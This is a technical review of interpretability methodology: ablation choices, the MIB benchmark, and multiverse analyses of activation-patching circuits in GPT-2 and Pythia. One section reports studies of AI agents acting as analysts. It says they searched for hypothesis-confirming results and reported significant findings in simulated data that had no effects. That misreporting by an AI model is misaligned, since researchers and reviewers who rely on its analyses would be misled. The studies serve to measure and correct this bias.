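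Results from trained models fit this explanation. ACDC recovered the published IOI circuit better with resample ablation (0.869) than with zero ablation (0.539), and the same was true for "greater than" (0.853 against 0.701) and docstrings (0.982 against 0.906). The studies that found those circuits had used mean or resample ablation. Zero ablation was perfect on the compiled models, where it should also have done worse if it were simply the worse method.

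The way a model is trained can similarly favor some ablation methods over others. *InterpBench* (2024) provides small transformers trained to implement known circuits, and the training used activations from other inputs. In these models, components outside the circuit have little or no effect under mean or resample ablation but significant effects under zero ablation.

### Unreliable scores or different tasks

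Sharkey and colleagues take the retests as evidence that faithfulness metrics can mislead. Miller and colleagues conclude instead that the ablation partly defines the task. On their account, an analyst should use zero ablation if the IOI circuit is meant to include whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it is meant to explain only how the model picks the right name. The two circuits may differ without either being wrong.

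The compiled model is strong evidence for this second reading, but only for some of the choices. Averaging over seven ABC prompts per template gives a poor estimate of the mean, and the remedy is to enlarge the set until the score stops changing. Neither the small set nor the order of averaging defines a separate task worth studying. For component type and token positions, the right test depends on how the circuit is specified. Miller and colleagues say that a circuit specified as edges needs an edge-level test, and one specified by position needs a test that separates positions. By that standard, the score above 100% counts against the IOI circuit as published and isn't the answer to a different question.

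The second reading is also easy to abuse. If an analyst can attribute every bad score to a different task, they can keep trying ablations until the circuit scores well, then declare that the task matching that ablation was the intended one. Naming the ablation in the claim only helps if the analyst chose it for a reason that doesn't depend on the score. The claim "These heads select the right name, given that the model is about to produce a name" meets this condition because it implies mean or resample ablation before anyone runs the test.

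Li and Janson argue that one ablation is in fact the right one for measuring importance. They define a component's importance by the best performance the model could achieve without any information from it. Their optimal ablation replaces the component's activation with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

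Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on prompt $x$, $M(x, a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. Zero and mean ablation also use constants, and resample ablation with randomly drawn prompts uses a random mixture of constants, whose average damage can't be lower than that of the best one. Any extra damage these methods do must therefore come from spoofing.

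That extra damage is large. For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small on IOI, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling from other IOI prompts, and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. But it did 88.9% as much damage as patching from a matching ABC prompt, which supports using carefully matched prompts where they exist.

Optimal ablation handles spoofing well, but the circuit still depends on the task definition because the best constant depends on the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$. If every prompt calls for a name, the constant can carry the information that a name comes next, so the analyst again takes for granted whatever the prompts have in common. Studying that shared part requires different prompts or a different ablation.

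Some recent papers test more than one intervention. Li and Subramani call zero an arbitrary ablation value and repeat their main experiments with mean ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the effects of fixed sets of heads under removal and under patching in both directions. It does not assume that one circuit is right for every intervention.

### What the MIB benchmark standardizes

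Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark that compares circuit-finding methods on four tasks. It gives every prompt a fixed corrupted partner, measures logit difference, and evaluates all circuits by resample ablation from the partner prompt. Its faithfulness formula also includes a baseline, the logit difference with every component ablated:

$$f = \frac{LD_{\text{circuit}} - LD_{\text{empty}}}{LD_{\text{model}} - LD_{\text{empty}}}$$

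The baseline can change a score a lot. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model and −4 when every component's activation comes from a corrupted prompt with the opposite answer. A circuit with a logit difference of 0, which favors neither answer, scores 0% by Miller and colleagues' formula but 0.5 on MIB.

MIB computes $f$ for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and summarizes the resulting curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues separate the two because researchers had used "faithfulness" both for how well a circuit performs and for how closely it matches the model. One method reached a CPR of 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2, which is only possible if many of its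 circuits scored far above the full model. That is a good result by CPR, but Miller and colleagues treat scores well above 100% as a warning.

Averaging over circuit sizes removes one arbitrary choice, the cut-off, but gives most of the weight to very large circuits. The area is taken over the proportion of edges, so circuits with more than 50% of the model's edges get half the weight, while circuits with up to 2%, the range where published circuits usually fall, get only about 2%. A method could do badly in that range and still get an excellent CMD.

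*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD for another reason. A method that correctly finds strong negative components will include them early, which lowers $f$ and worsens the score. The objection is partly valid for small circuits, where a negative head may be included before the heads it counteracts, but small circuits hardly affect the total score.

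Mueller and colleagues write that the corrupted input and the metric each largely define the task, and they don't present their own settings as the only correct ones. Standardizing one set of choices, as MIB does, still makes methods easier to compare. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, could compare its attribution method with the benchmark's published results without rerunning the older methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* kept the same evaluation for new entries.

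Standardization also favours methods that use the same type of ablation as the test. On IOI in GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it searched for circuits with resample ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues expected such a gap because the evaluation also uses resample ablation. The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, for which it scores the edges directly, without ablation. On that model, resample ablation scored lowest, at 0.73, compared with 0.77 for optimal ablation and 0.78 for mean ablation (higher is better). These differences are small and come from one model, but they provide no evidence that resample ablation finds the true edges more reliably.

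## Building a multiverse and a specification curve

MIB fixes one set of choices for everyone so that circuit-finding methods can be compared. In a multiverse analysis, the analyst instead tests one claim under every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. Readers can then see how often the claim holds and which choices it depends on. A specification curve plots those results in order of size.

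### Origins in psychology

The term "multiverse analysis" dates from 2016, when researchers reanalysed one of the fertility studies that Gelman and Loken had discussed. The study had found that single women were less religious on fertile days than on other days, while women in relationships were more religious (p = .012 in the first of two samples). The analysis required five choices, including which days to call fertile and whether a woman who was dating one person counted as single. Reasonable options for these choices gave 180 combinations for the first sample, 60 of which were inconsistent. Only 7 of the remaining 120 gave a significant result. In the second sample, 88 of 210 did, and much of the disagreement came from an ambiguous questionnaire item about relationships, which clearer wording could have fixed.

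*What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, treats that reanalysis, which Gelman worked on, mainly as a critique of one study. The reanalysis took its alternatives from the original team's own papers, so the team could hardly call them unreasonable.

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) turned the idea into three steps. First, the analyst lists the reasonable specifications, meaning those that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate one another. Next, the analyst runs them all and plots the estimates from smallest to largest, marking below each estimate the choices that produced it. Finally, the analyst tests whether the curve as a whole would be surprising if there were no effect.

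Their main example is a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They found 1,728 reasonable specifications, and 1,704 of them estimated more deaths for feminine names. That looks overwhelming, but 1,728 analyses of the same storms will tend to agree whatever the truth is. To see how much agreement arises by chance, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the storms, which destroys any real link, and reran every specification on 500 shuffled datasets. The joint p-value is the share of shuffled datasets that match or beat the real one on some summary $T$ of the curve:

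$$p = \frac{\#\{b : T(D_b) \ge T(D)\}}{B}$$

Here $D$ is the real dataset, $D_b$ is a shuffled one, and $B$ is 500. Exact ties count half. For the share of estimates with the same sign, p was .156. For the number of significant results, p was .85, because only 37 specifications were significant in the real data and 425 of the shuffled datasets had at least 37. In a second example, by contrast, a field experiment found that job applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer calls from employers in all 90 specifications. The difference was significant in 85 of them, and the p-value for that count was below .002.

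Specifications in a patching study share a model, a set of prompts and most of their settings, so agreement among a hundred of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent experiments.

### A grid for one patching claim

*Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers in several fields, recommends deciding what the multiverse is for before listing any options. A multiverse can measure how much results vary, find the choices responsible, or support a conclusion about the effect itself. For patching, that means starting from one written claim, such as "the MLPs that matter most for factual recall in GPT-2 XL are in the middle layers".

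The next step is to list the choices. Each option should have a precedent, because an option without one is easy to add or drop after seeing the results.

| Choice | Options | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Gaussian noise; another noise distribution; token replacement | Meng and colleagues for both kinds of noise; Zhang and Nanda for replacement |
| Metric | Probability; logit difference; KL divergence | Zhang and Nanda |
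| Direction | Denoising; noising | Heimersheim and Nanda |
| Window | 1, 5 or 10 layers | Meng and colleagues for 1 and 10; *Does Localization Inform Editing?* for 5 |
| Position rule | Last subject token; whichever token has the largest effect | Meng and colleagues; *Does Localization Inform Editing?* |

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 108 specifications. Short and colleagues stress that the analyst must judge whole combinations, because two options that are each defensible may not work together. For example, noising starts from the clean run, where the KL divergence from the clean output is zero. Corrupting any component can only raise the divergence, whether that component was helping or hurting, so noising with KL divergence can't support a claim about which MLPs help recall. Excluding that combination removes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 specifications and leaves 90.

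All 90 specifications should use the same prompts, such as Zhang and Nanda's 145 pairs. Noise can be applied to many more facts than token replacement can, but if the extra facts were used only for noise, the two methods would be compared on different samples.

Every metric can be computed from the same patched runs, and a sweep over every token includes the results for the last subject token. Only corruption, direction and window need separate sweeps, for a total of 18. With 48 layers, about ten tokens per prompt and 290 prompts (each pair used both ways round), one sweep takes about 139,000 patched runs and all 18 take 2.5 million. Ten noise draws per prompt would raise that to about 17.5 million. These are very short runs of a small model, so one modern GPU could finish them within a day. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random sample of a few thousand specifications when a grid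 is too large to run in full.

A fixed rule then has to turn each specification's result into a conclusion. For example, the rule could take the largest average effect among the middle layers, subtract the largest average effect anywhere else, and express the difference as a percentage of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. A difference above +5% would count as "middle", one below −5% as "elsewhere", and anything between as "no clear peak".

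A band such as layers 10 to 24 (counting from 0) is a better definition of "middle" than the middle third of the model. Equal thirds would put a boundary between layers 15 and 16, right where the published peaks are, so two analyses that nearly agreed could count as opposites. The band and the ±5 are choices too, but the analyst can repeat the classification with other values without new runs.

### Reading the curve

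The table below shows a specification curve vertically, with invented numbers. It covers 12 of the 90 specifications, all of which use denoising at the last subject token, with Gaussian noise or replacement, any of the three metrics, and windows of one or ten layers.

| Middle minus elsewhere | Corruption | Metric | Window | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +14 | Noise | Probability | 10 | Middle |
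| +11 | Noise | KL divergence | 10 | Middle |
| +9 | Noise | Logit difference | 10 | Middle |
| +8 | Replacement | Probability | 10 | Middle |
| +7 | Replacement | KL divergence | 10 | Middle |
| +6 | Noise | Probability | 1 | Middle |
| +4 | Noise | KL divergence | 1 | No clear peak |
| +2 | Noise | Logit difference | 1 | No clear peak |
| +1 | Replacement | Logit difference | 10 | No clear peak |
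| −2 | Replacement | Probability | 1 | No clear peak |
| −7 | Replacement | KL divergence | 1 | Elsewhere |
| −9 | Replacement | Logit difference | 1 | Elsewhere |

Two numbers summarize the last column. The modal share is the fraction of specifications that support the most common conclusion, here 6/12 = 0.5. The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random, lead to different conclusions. If $N$ specifications split into groups of size $n_k$, then

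$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

For groups of 6, 4 and 2, this is 1 − (30 + 12 + 2)/132 = 0.67. Counting pairs gives the same answer, since 44 of the 66 possible pairs disagree. The 73% figure from *Explanation Multiplicity* is a flip rate.

Two multiverses can have the same modal share but different flip rates. An even split between two conclusions would also have a modal share of 0.5, but a flip rate of only 0.55. The flip rate also depends on how finely the rule divides the conclusions. Merging "no clear peak" with "elsewhere" would lower it from 0.67 to 0.55 without changing any measurements.

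Neither number is the probability that a conclusion is true. Rohrer and colleagues warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers mistake the most frequent result for the most likely one. Frequency depends on which options the analyst put in the grid. The full grid has two kinds of noise and one kind of replacement, so two thirds of its specifications use noise. If every noise specification gave "middle" and no replacement specification did, the modal share would be about 0.67, and dropping one kind of noise would cut it to 0.5.

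It is usually more useful to know which choices change the conclusion. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, measure this by comparing specifications that differ in one choice and nothing else. If $f(j, b)$ is the result with option $j$ for choice $i$ and background $b$ for all the other choices, then

$$\text{importance}(i) = \Lambda_b\Big(\Phi\big(\{f(j,b)\}_j\big)\Big)$$

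$\Phi$ measures the spread within each set of specifications that differ in only one choice, and $\Lambda$ combines these spreads across sets. When the outcome is a conclusion, $\Phi$ can be the share of pairs that disagree, and $\Lambda$ can be the mean. The window matters most in the invented curve, where widening it from one layer to ten changes the conclusion in 5 of 6 comparisons (0.83). Switching the corruption changes the conclusion in 4 of 6 (0.67), and switching the metric changes it in 6 of 12 (0.50).

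Many researchers instead fit a regression that predicts the result from the choices and use its coefficients to judge how much each choice matters. Rewolinski and colleagues found that such models often fit a multiverse poorly, partly because an additive regression misses interactions between choices. The curve above shows such an interaction, since the metric affects the conclusion everywhere except under noise with ten-layer windows. Comparing neighbouring specifications directly requires no fitted model, and nearly all of them are available in a patching study.

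### Options that answer different questions

The main objection to a multiverse is that it can mix analyses that were not meant to measure the same thing. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) simulated 300 people in whom inflammation raised depression, with a true standardized effect of 0.20. They then built a multiverse by mechanically combining 19 ways to measure inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers. The 1,216 results ranged from −0.16 to 0.25, with a median of 0.01, so anyone who relied on the median would have wrongly concluded that inflammation has no effect.

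The effect disappeared partly because half of the specifications controlled for fatigue. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, and controlling for a shared consequence distorts the relation between its causes. Those specifications were wrong, but they counted as much as the right ones in the grid. The problem grows quickly with the number of choices. If there are five choices with three options each, and only one option per choice is justified, then only 1 of the 243 specifications is justified.

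Del Giudice and Gangestad name three ways in which options can fail to be equivalent. They may measure the same thing with different accuracy, estimate different effects, or differ in statistical power. They then sort choices into three types:

- Type E (equivalent): there is good reason to expect the options to give practically the same answer. These belong in one multiverse.
- Type N (non-equivalent): the options differ in a known way, and some suit the question better. The analyst should drop the worse ones or analyse them separately.
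- Type U (uncertain): nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, or which is better. The analyst should explore them in separate multiverses.

Patching direction is Type N for most claims, because noising and denoising measure different effects. With ABC prompts, for example, S-Inhibition Head 8.6 ranks first under noising but has almost no effect under denoising. If a multiverse analysis tested whether head 8.6 matters for IOI and used each direction in half of its specifications, the flip rate would be about 0.5 even if no other choice made a difference. That rate would look like serious instability, even though the two findings don't conflict.

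Rohrer and colleagues put the requirement in terms of the estimand, the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate. If the specifications have different estimands, their spread combines uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about which question is being asked. They cite Auspurg's reanalysis of a published multiverse that had reported large variability. Once Auspurg fixed a clear estimand, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variability.

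By this standard, the 90 specifications should be split into two multiverses, one for "restoring middle-layer MLPs brings recall back" (54 denoising specifications) and one for "recall needs middle-layer MLPs" (36 noising specifications). Denoising and noising have different estimands even when their results agree closely. The two directions ranked heads almost identically on subject–verb agreement, but nobody could have assumed that before running both.

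The other choices are harder to sort.

| Choice | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian or other noise | E | Both scramble the same tokens, if the amplitudes match |
| Noise or replacement | U | Replacement adds a rival subject; noise may make the model malfunction |
| Metric | U | All three respond to recall, but to different parts of the output |
| Window | N | Ten layers restored together can do what no single layer does |
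| Position rule | N or U | N if the claim names a token, otherwise U |

If we applied this table strictly, every multiverse would contain only one or two specifications, because only the two kinds of noise are equivalent. The analyst would then be back to reporting single analyses.

The breadth of a paper's claim determines which specifications to test it with. The claim is usually that middle-layer MLPs recall facts, rather than that restoring ten-layer windows under Gaussian noise raises the probability of the right answer. Other researchers treat results from any corruption, metric or window as evidence about the broad claim, so it should hold under all of those options. If it doesn't, the analyst can narrow it to the specifications that support it, but then has to publish the narrow version. Patching direction is different because "the model needs this component" and "this component can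 restore the answer" are already separate claims in plain English.

Rohrer and colleagues add that a multiverse meant to criticize a paper may mix estimands if the researchers could plausibly have reported any of them. When a paper says only that a head "matters", the choice between noising and denoising is a researcher degree of freedom, and a mixed multiverse exposes it. But the same multiverse would give a poor estimate of how much the head matters.

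They also doubt that sorting choices into types resolves much in practice, because the sorting depends on the researcher's knowledge and Type U is probably common. Without pre-registration, a researcher could also call options equivalent whenever that favored the preferred result. A patching study can reduce these problems by publishing all 90 results with their settings and reporting the flip rate separately for each direction. Someone who disagrees with the grouping can then recompute the flip rates in minutes.

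### What to compare the curve with

The joint test of Simonsohn and colleagues needs data in which the effect is absent by construction. Its use is disputed even in psychology. R-universe's *Inference with specification curve analysis* explains that specr, a software package for specification curves, long left the test out because its developers were unsure when it is appropriate. For patching, "no effect at all" is a particularly weak null hypothesis, because few components have an effect of exactly zero and almost any difference becomes significant with enough prompts. It is better to test what the same pipeline produces when the structure in the claim is missing. This can be done in several ways, which rule out different explanations.

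The nearest equivalent of shuffling hurricane names is to rotate each prompt's curve of effects by a random number of layers, using the same rotation in every specification, and then recompute all the conclusions. Repeating this many times shows how often the analyst would pick the middle layers if each prompt's peak were at a random depth. The test needs no new model runs, but it is easy to pass. Averaged over 290 prompts, the rotated curves are almost flat, so even a slight real concentration of effects in the middle layers will exceed them.

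A placebo patch tests whether patching itself disturbs the model's output. It uses activations from a prompt with the same answer as the receiving prompt, such as activations from "The Louvre is in" patched into "The Eiffel Tower is in". Both prompts have the answer "Paris", so the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" should hardly change. If it changes by 4% of the usual gap, a 4% effect from another patch is little evidence that the patched component matters. Placebo results can also help justify the ±5 threshold, which is otherwise arbitrary.

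The most demanding comparison uses an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study that put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions. The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem, because feature attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternative hypotheses about what the network computes.

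For patching, the test is to run the whole grid on a model with the same architecture but random weights. If many specifications still give "middle" as the result, the architecture or the method probably produces the pattern. An untrained model can't do the task, so the gap between its clean and corrupted runs is close to zero, and dividing effects by that gap gives meaningless percentages. The analyst therefore has to compare raw effects, or only the layer where the peak falls.

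Randomizing one part and leaving the rest of the model intact avoids this. Makelov and colleagues randomized an MLP this way, and their test also shows why the baseline should include every step of the original analysis. The search for the best direction produced the misleading result, so patching a random direction in the randomized MLP would have been a much weaker test than repeating the search there.

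### AI analysts and cheap multiverses

AI agents can now think of the options for a multiverse and write the code for them, which until recently was the laborious part. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), agents analysed three datasets in 4,946 independent runs, and an AI auditor passed 3,303 of the runs as valid. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) collected 4,392 reviewed specifications on whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, for about $100. Neither study involved patching, but agents that can write regression code can also write the code for a patching sweep.

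Agents can also find choices that the researcher overlooked. Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions into a fixed list of 21 kinds, and *ForkSCOPE* reports that 33% of 1,120 decisions fitted none of them. A hand-made grid of five patching choices probably also omits some, such as how to filter the facts that enter the study.

However, agents can search for a wanted result just as easily. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents instructions that ranged from scepticism about the hypothesis to open encouragement to look for support. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most encouraging instructions than with the most sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement and 23% of the neutral ones, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

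Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference in that study. Miao and colleagues told agents only that they were, for example, for or against immigration, and asked for a rigorous analysis. The gap between the two groups' reported effects was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real relation. The studies' results may differ because each of Miao and colleagues' agents had to fit 100 specifications and then pick one, which gave a mild preference many chances to affect the result. In the first round of ten, the two groups' results were nearly identical.

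Reviewers would have caught little of this. An AI reviewer passed 86% of those reports, and most of the human experts on each panel found no major error in 31 of the 40 they checked. Miao and colleagues therefore propose judging a result by its place among the analyses that someone could have reported. Their m-value for a reported result $t_0$ is

$$m = 2 \min\{\Pr[T \le t_0],\ \Pr[T \ge t_0]\}$$

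where $T$ is the result of a specification drawn at random from the multiverse. In the invented curve, only one specification in 12 gives a contrast of +14 or more, so a paper that reported that one alone would have an m-value of 2 × 1/12 = 0.17. The m-value depends on the grid as much as the modal share does, and a low one isn't proof of selective reporting, since the most extreme specification may also be the best.

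Newer agents have the same weakness. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant one between 54% and 98% of the time. Unlike a human analyst, an agent can start again with no memory of the first attempt, so Gunsilius and colleagues rerun it on many subsamples of the data. They divide how often it chooses the same analysis when that analysis looks favourable by how often it chooses it overall. This ratio, $\lambda$, measures how much the result influenced the choice, and by Bayes' rule it is also the factor by which the selection inflated the evidence. One agent, which had explicitly tried to restrain its search, had a ratio of 2.42, which means a reported p-value of .03 is really about .07.

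Patching studies seldom report p-values, but replaying the agent on subsets of the prompts would still be informative. An agent that picks ten-layer windows on every subset has a stable preference, but if it picks them only on subsets where they produce a sharp peak, it is choosing the window based on the peak.

A multiverse doesn't remove the temptation to search for a preferred result, because an analyst can search over grids too. In the invented curve, an analyst who included only ten-layer windows would report a modal share of 0.83 for "middle", while one who included only single layers would report 0.5 for "no clear peak". An agent could try hundreds of grids overnight, which weakens Simonsohn and colleagues' argument that it is harder to select a whole family of analyses unnoticed than a single one. Their argument was fair when people built the families by hand. Registering the grid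 before running it prevents most of this searching. Bertran and colleagues also want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code and data.

Publishing the alternatives also helps readers. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 48 people in which those who saw a single AI analysis with an extreme result gave it too much weight. Those who saw several ended up closer to the median of the multiverse, and seeing nine analyses helped little more than seeing three. A patching paper with room for only one figure could therefore print three or four contrasting heatmaps and put the full curve in an appendix.

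## A worked multiverse: 15,840 analyses of one circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Mahale ran a multiverse analysis of this kind on a published circuit. The study was motivated by an upcoming EU requirement that providers of high-risk AI systems file technical documentation describing how a system reaches its decisions. A circuit is an obvious basis for such a description, so Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software, but different defensible settings, would file the same one.

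The model is GPT-2 small and the task is IOI. They make a fair test case because the circuit for this task is one of the best understood in any language model.

### From a circuit to a filed statement

The grid has seven axes, including the metric, corruption, ablation and random seed. Every option comes from a published implementation. Crossing the axes gives 15,840 specifications, which Mahale registered before running them.

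A threshold rule picks the circuit size for each specification, so size isn't one of the axes. The rule chooses from ten sizes between 10 and 10,000 edges, out of 32,491 in the whole model. A short program then turns the circuit into a structured statement modelled on Annex IV of the EU's AI Act, which lists what the documentation must contain. The statement includes a band of layers and a size class, so in effect it might read "a small circuit in the late layers". The program is deterministic, so identical circuits get identical statements and nobody's choice of words can create a disagreement.

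Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a statement.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Flip rate (chance that two random specifications disagree) | 73.2% |
| Modal share (specifications behind the commonest statement) | 41.1% |
| Flip rate with the metric fixed | 59.4% |
| Flip rate with circuit size fixed | 27.5% |
| Median Jaccard index between two circuits' edges | 0.04 |
| Prompts on which two circuits are both right or both wrong | 60.3% |
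| The same agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) | 0.015 |

The two most common statements contradict each other because one refers to early layers and the other to late layers. The metric matters more than any other registered choice, but standardizing it removes only 13.8 of the 73.2 points. Mahale concludes that a regulator can't solve the problem by standardizing one setting.

The flip rate's 95% confidence interval, 72.5% to 73.8%, is narrow because there are thousands of specifications. It can't be used to infer the flip rate for other models or tasks.

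### How circuit size distorts the pooled figures

Fixing circuit size lowers the flip rate by 45.7 points, more than three times as much as fixing the metric. Mahale reports this and breaks the results down by size. The table also shows the baseline flip rate for random circuits.

| Edges | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
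| 20 | 489 | 33.8% | 66.2% |
| 50 | 519 | 46.4% | 73.1% |
| 100 | 242 | 57.9% | 65.8% |
| 200 | 199 | 51.2% | 63.7% |
| 500 | 236 | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51.3% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57.1% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

A third of the circuits have 10 edges and more than a third have at least 5,000, so most pairs of circuits differ in size. The counts in the table imply that only 21% of pairs have the same size. Those pairs disagree 27.5% of the time, while pairs of different sizes disagree about 85% of the time. Part of that 85% is automatic, because the statement includes a size class. When Mahale held size fixed and also removed it from the statement, the flip rate was 27.1%, still above the threshold set in advance.

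The 27.5% flip rate among circuits of equal size is also an average over groups that behave differently. Circuits with 5,000 edges all get the same statement as one another, and so do those with 10,000. These two groups make up 40% of the same-size pairs and contain no disagreements. Without them, the flip rate is about 45%.

The 2,692 largest circuits also explain much of the conflict between early and late layers. If both sizes get the same statement, as seems likely, it must be the most common one, because a flip rate of 73.2% is too high for another group that large to exist alongside the 41.1% of specifications that give the most common statement. The largest circuits would then make up 87% of the specifications behind that statement, and the second most common statement would come entirely from circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer. Analysts who disagree about early and late layers could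 therefore be describing very different objects, such as a circuit containing a third of the model and a circuit of ten edges.

The low overlap has a similar cause, since two circuits of very different sizes have a low Jaccard index even when one contains the other. If every smaller circuit in the sample lay wholly inside every larger one, and all circuits of equal size were identical, the sizes in the table would still give a median index of only 0.05. Mahale found a median of 0.04 and calls the circuits "structurally near-disjoint", but the sizes alone would produce a median about this low. Overlap between circuits of equal size would be much more informative.

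Discovered circuits are more consistent than random circuits with the same mix of sizes. Their flip rate over all same-size pairs is 27.5%, compared with about 42% for the random circuits, and they are clearly more consistent among circuits with up to 200 edges. The pooled data show the reverse, with a lower flip rate for random circuits, because large random circuits always get the same statement. A sample of 1,000 random edges spreads over the layers in nearly the same proportions every time, whereas ten random edges can easily fall mostly in early or mostly in late layers.

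The pooled comparison is right for circuits of 500 to 2,000 edges. In that range, random circuits nearly always get the same statement, while the statements for discovered circuits disagree about half the time. The discovery methods must be concentrating edges in particular layers, and in different layers under different settings. This difference is the study's best evidence that analysts' choices change the answer.

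### The 8,279 specifications without a statement

In the grid, 52.3% of specifications produced nothing that could go into a filing. Mahale set the threshold rule in advance and didn't repair specifications that failed it. One of the software library's seven documented objectives for finding circuits didn't run on IOI, the library's standard task.

Leaving failures alone is better than adjusting the rule until more of them pass. But specifications using some metrics survived more often than others, so the 73.2% describes a different mix of specifications from the one Mahale designed. Suppose there are two metrics, and each always leads to a different statement. If they survive equally often, the flip rate is 50%. If 90% of the surviving specifications use one metric, the flip rate falls to 18%, even though each metric still leads to the same statement as before. Uneven failures could have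 raised or lowered Mahale's figure.

If we also count "no statement" as a conclusion, it is the most common one, with a share of 52.3%, and the flip rate over all 15,840 specifications is 67%. That flip rate may be more relevant to a regulator, since an analyst whose settings produce no statement will probably change them until they produce one.

### Different circuits with the same function

The main objection to drawing strong conclusions from Mahale's flip rate comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Bayat Makou and three colleagues. They argue that two circuits can share few edges and still do the same job, so structural differences alone don't show that a model has several mechanisms.

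Their main task is copying. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. All the words in a prompt come from one frequency band, and the bands range from fairly rare to very common. The rule is the same for every band, so the model has no obvious need for a different mechanism in each. The researchers drew three fresh datasets for each of four bands and a mixed control condition. They then ran ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' edge-removing algorithm, on each dataset with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

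Circuits from different bands differed, but not much more than circuits from two datasets of the same band. To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that all five conditions shared and added the edges found in only one band's circuit. If those extra edges were specific to rare words, adding them should have helped mainly with rare words.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gained on own band (points) | Accuracy gained on other bands (points) |
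|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The extra edges helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own, while an equal number of random edges added only 1 to 3 points. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. Across repeated runs in Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three circuits for a band, but each circuit was about as accurate on the other datasets as on its own. The researchers call this pattern phantom specialization. Their explanation is that the model has redundant routes, and slight differences in the prompts decide which one a pruning algorithm keeps.

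This negative result is informative only if the method could have detected real specialization, so the researchers trained ten tiny transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. In six of the ten models, a separate ablation test confirmed that the copying rule depended on attention heads and the memorized rule on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

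Circuits also transferred well when the core tests were repeated on subject–verb agreement. Only Pythia-410M showed a statistically reliable advantage, of 1.9 points, for the band a circuit came from.

Transfer wasn't perfect, however. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on the more common ones, but circuits from the more common words reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the others, which probably explains the gap. Even if size is the only reason, two circuits are hard to call interchangeable when one is 20 points worse at part of the task.

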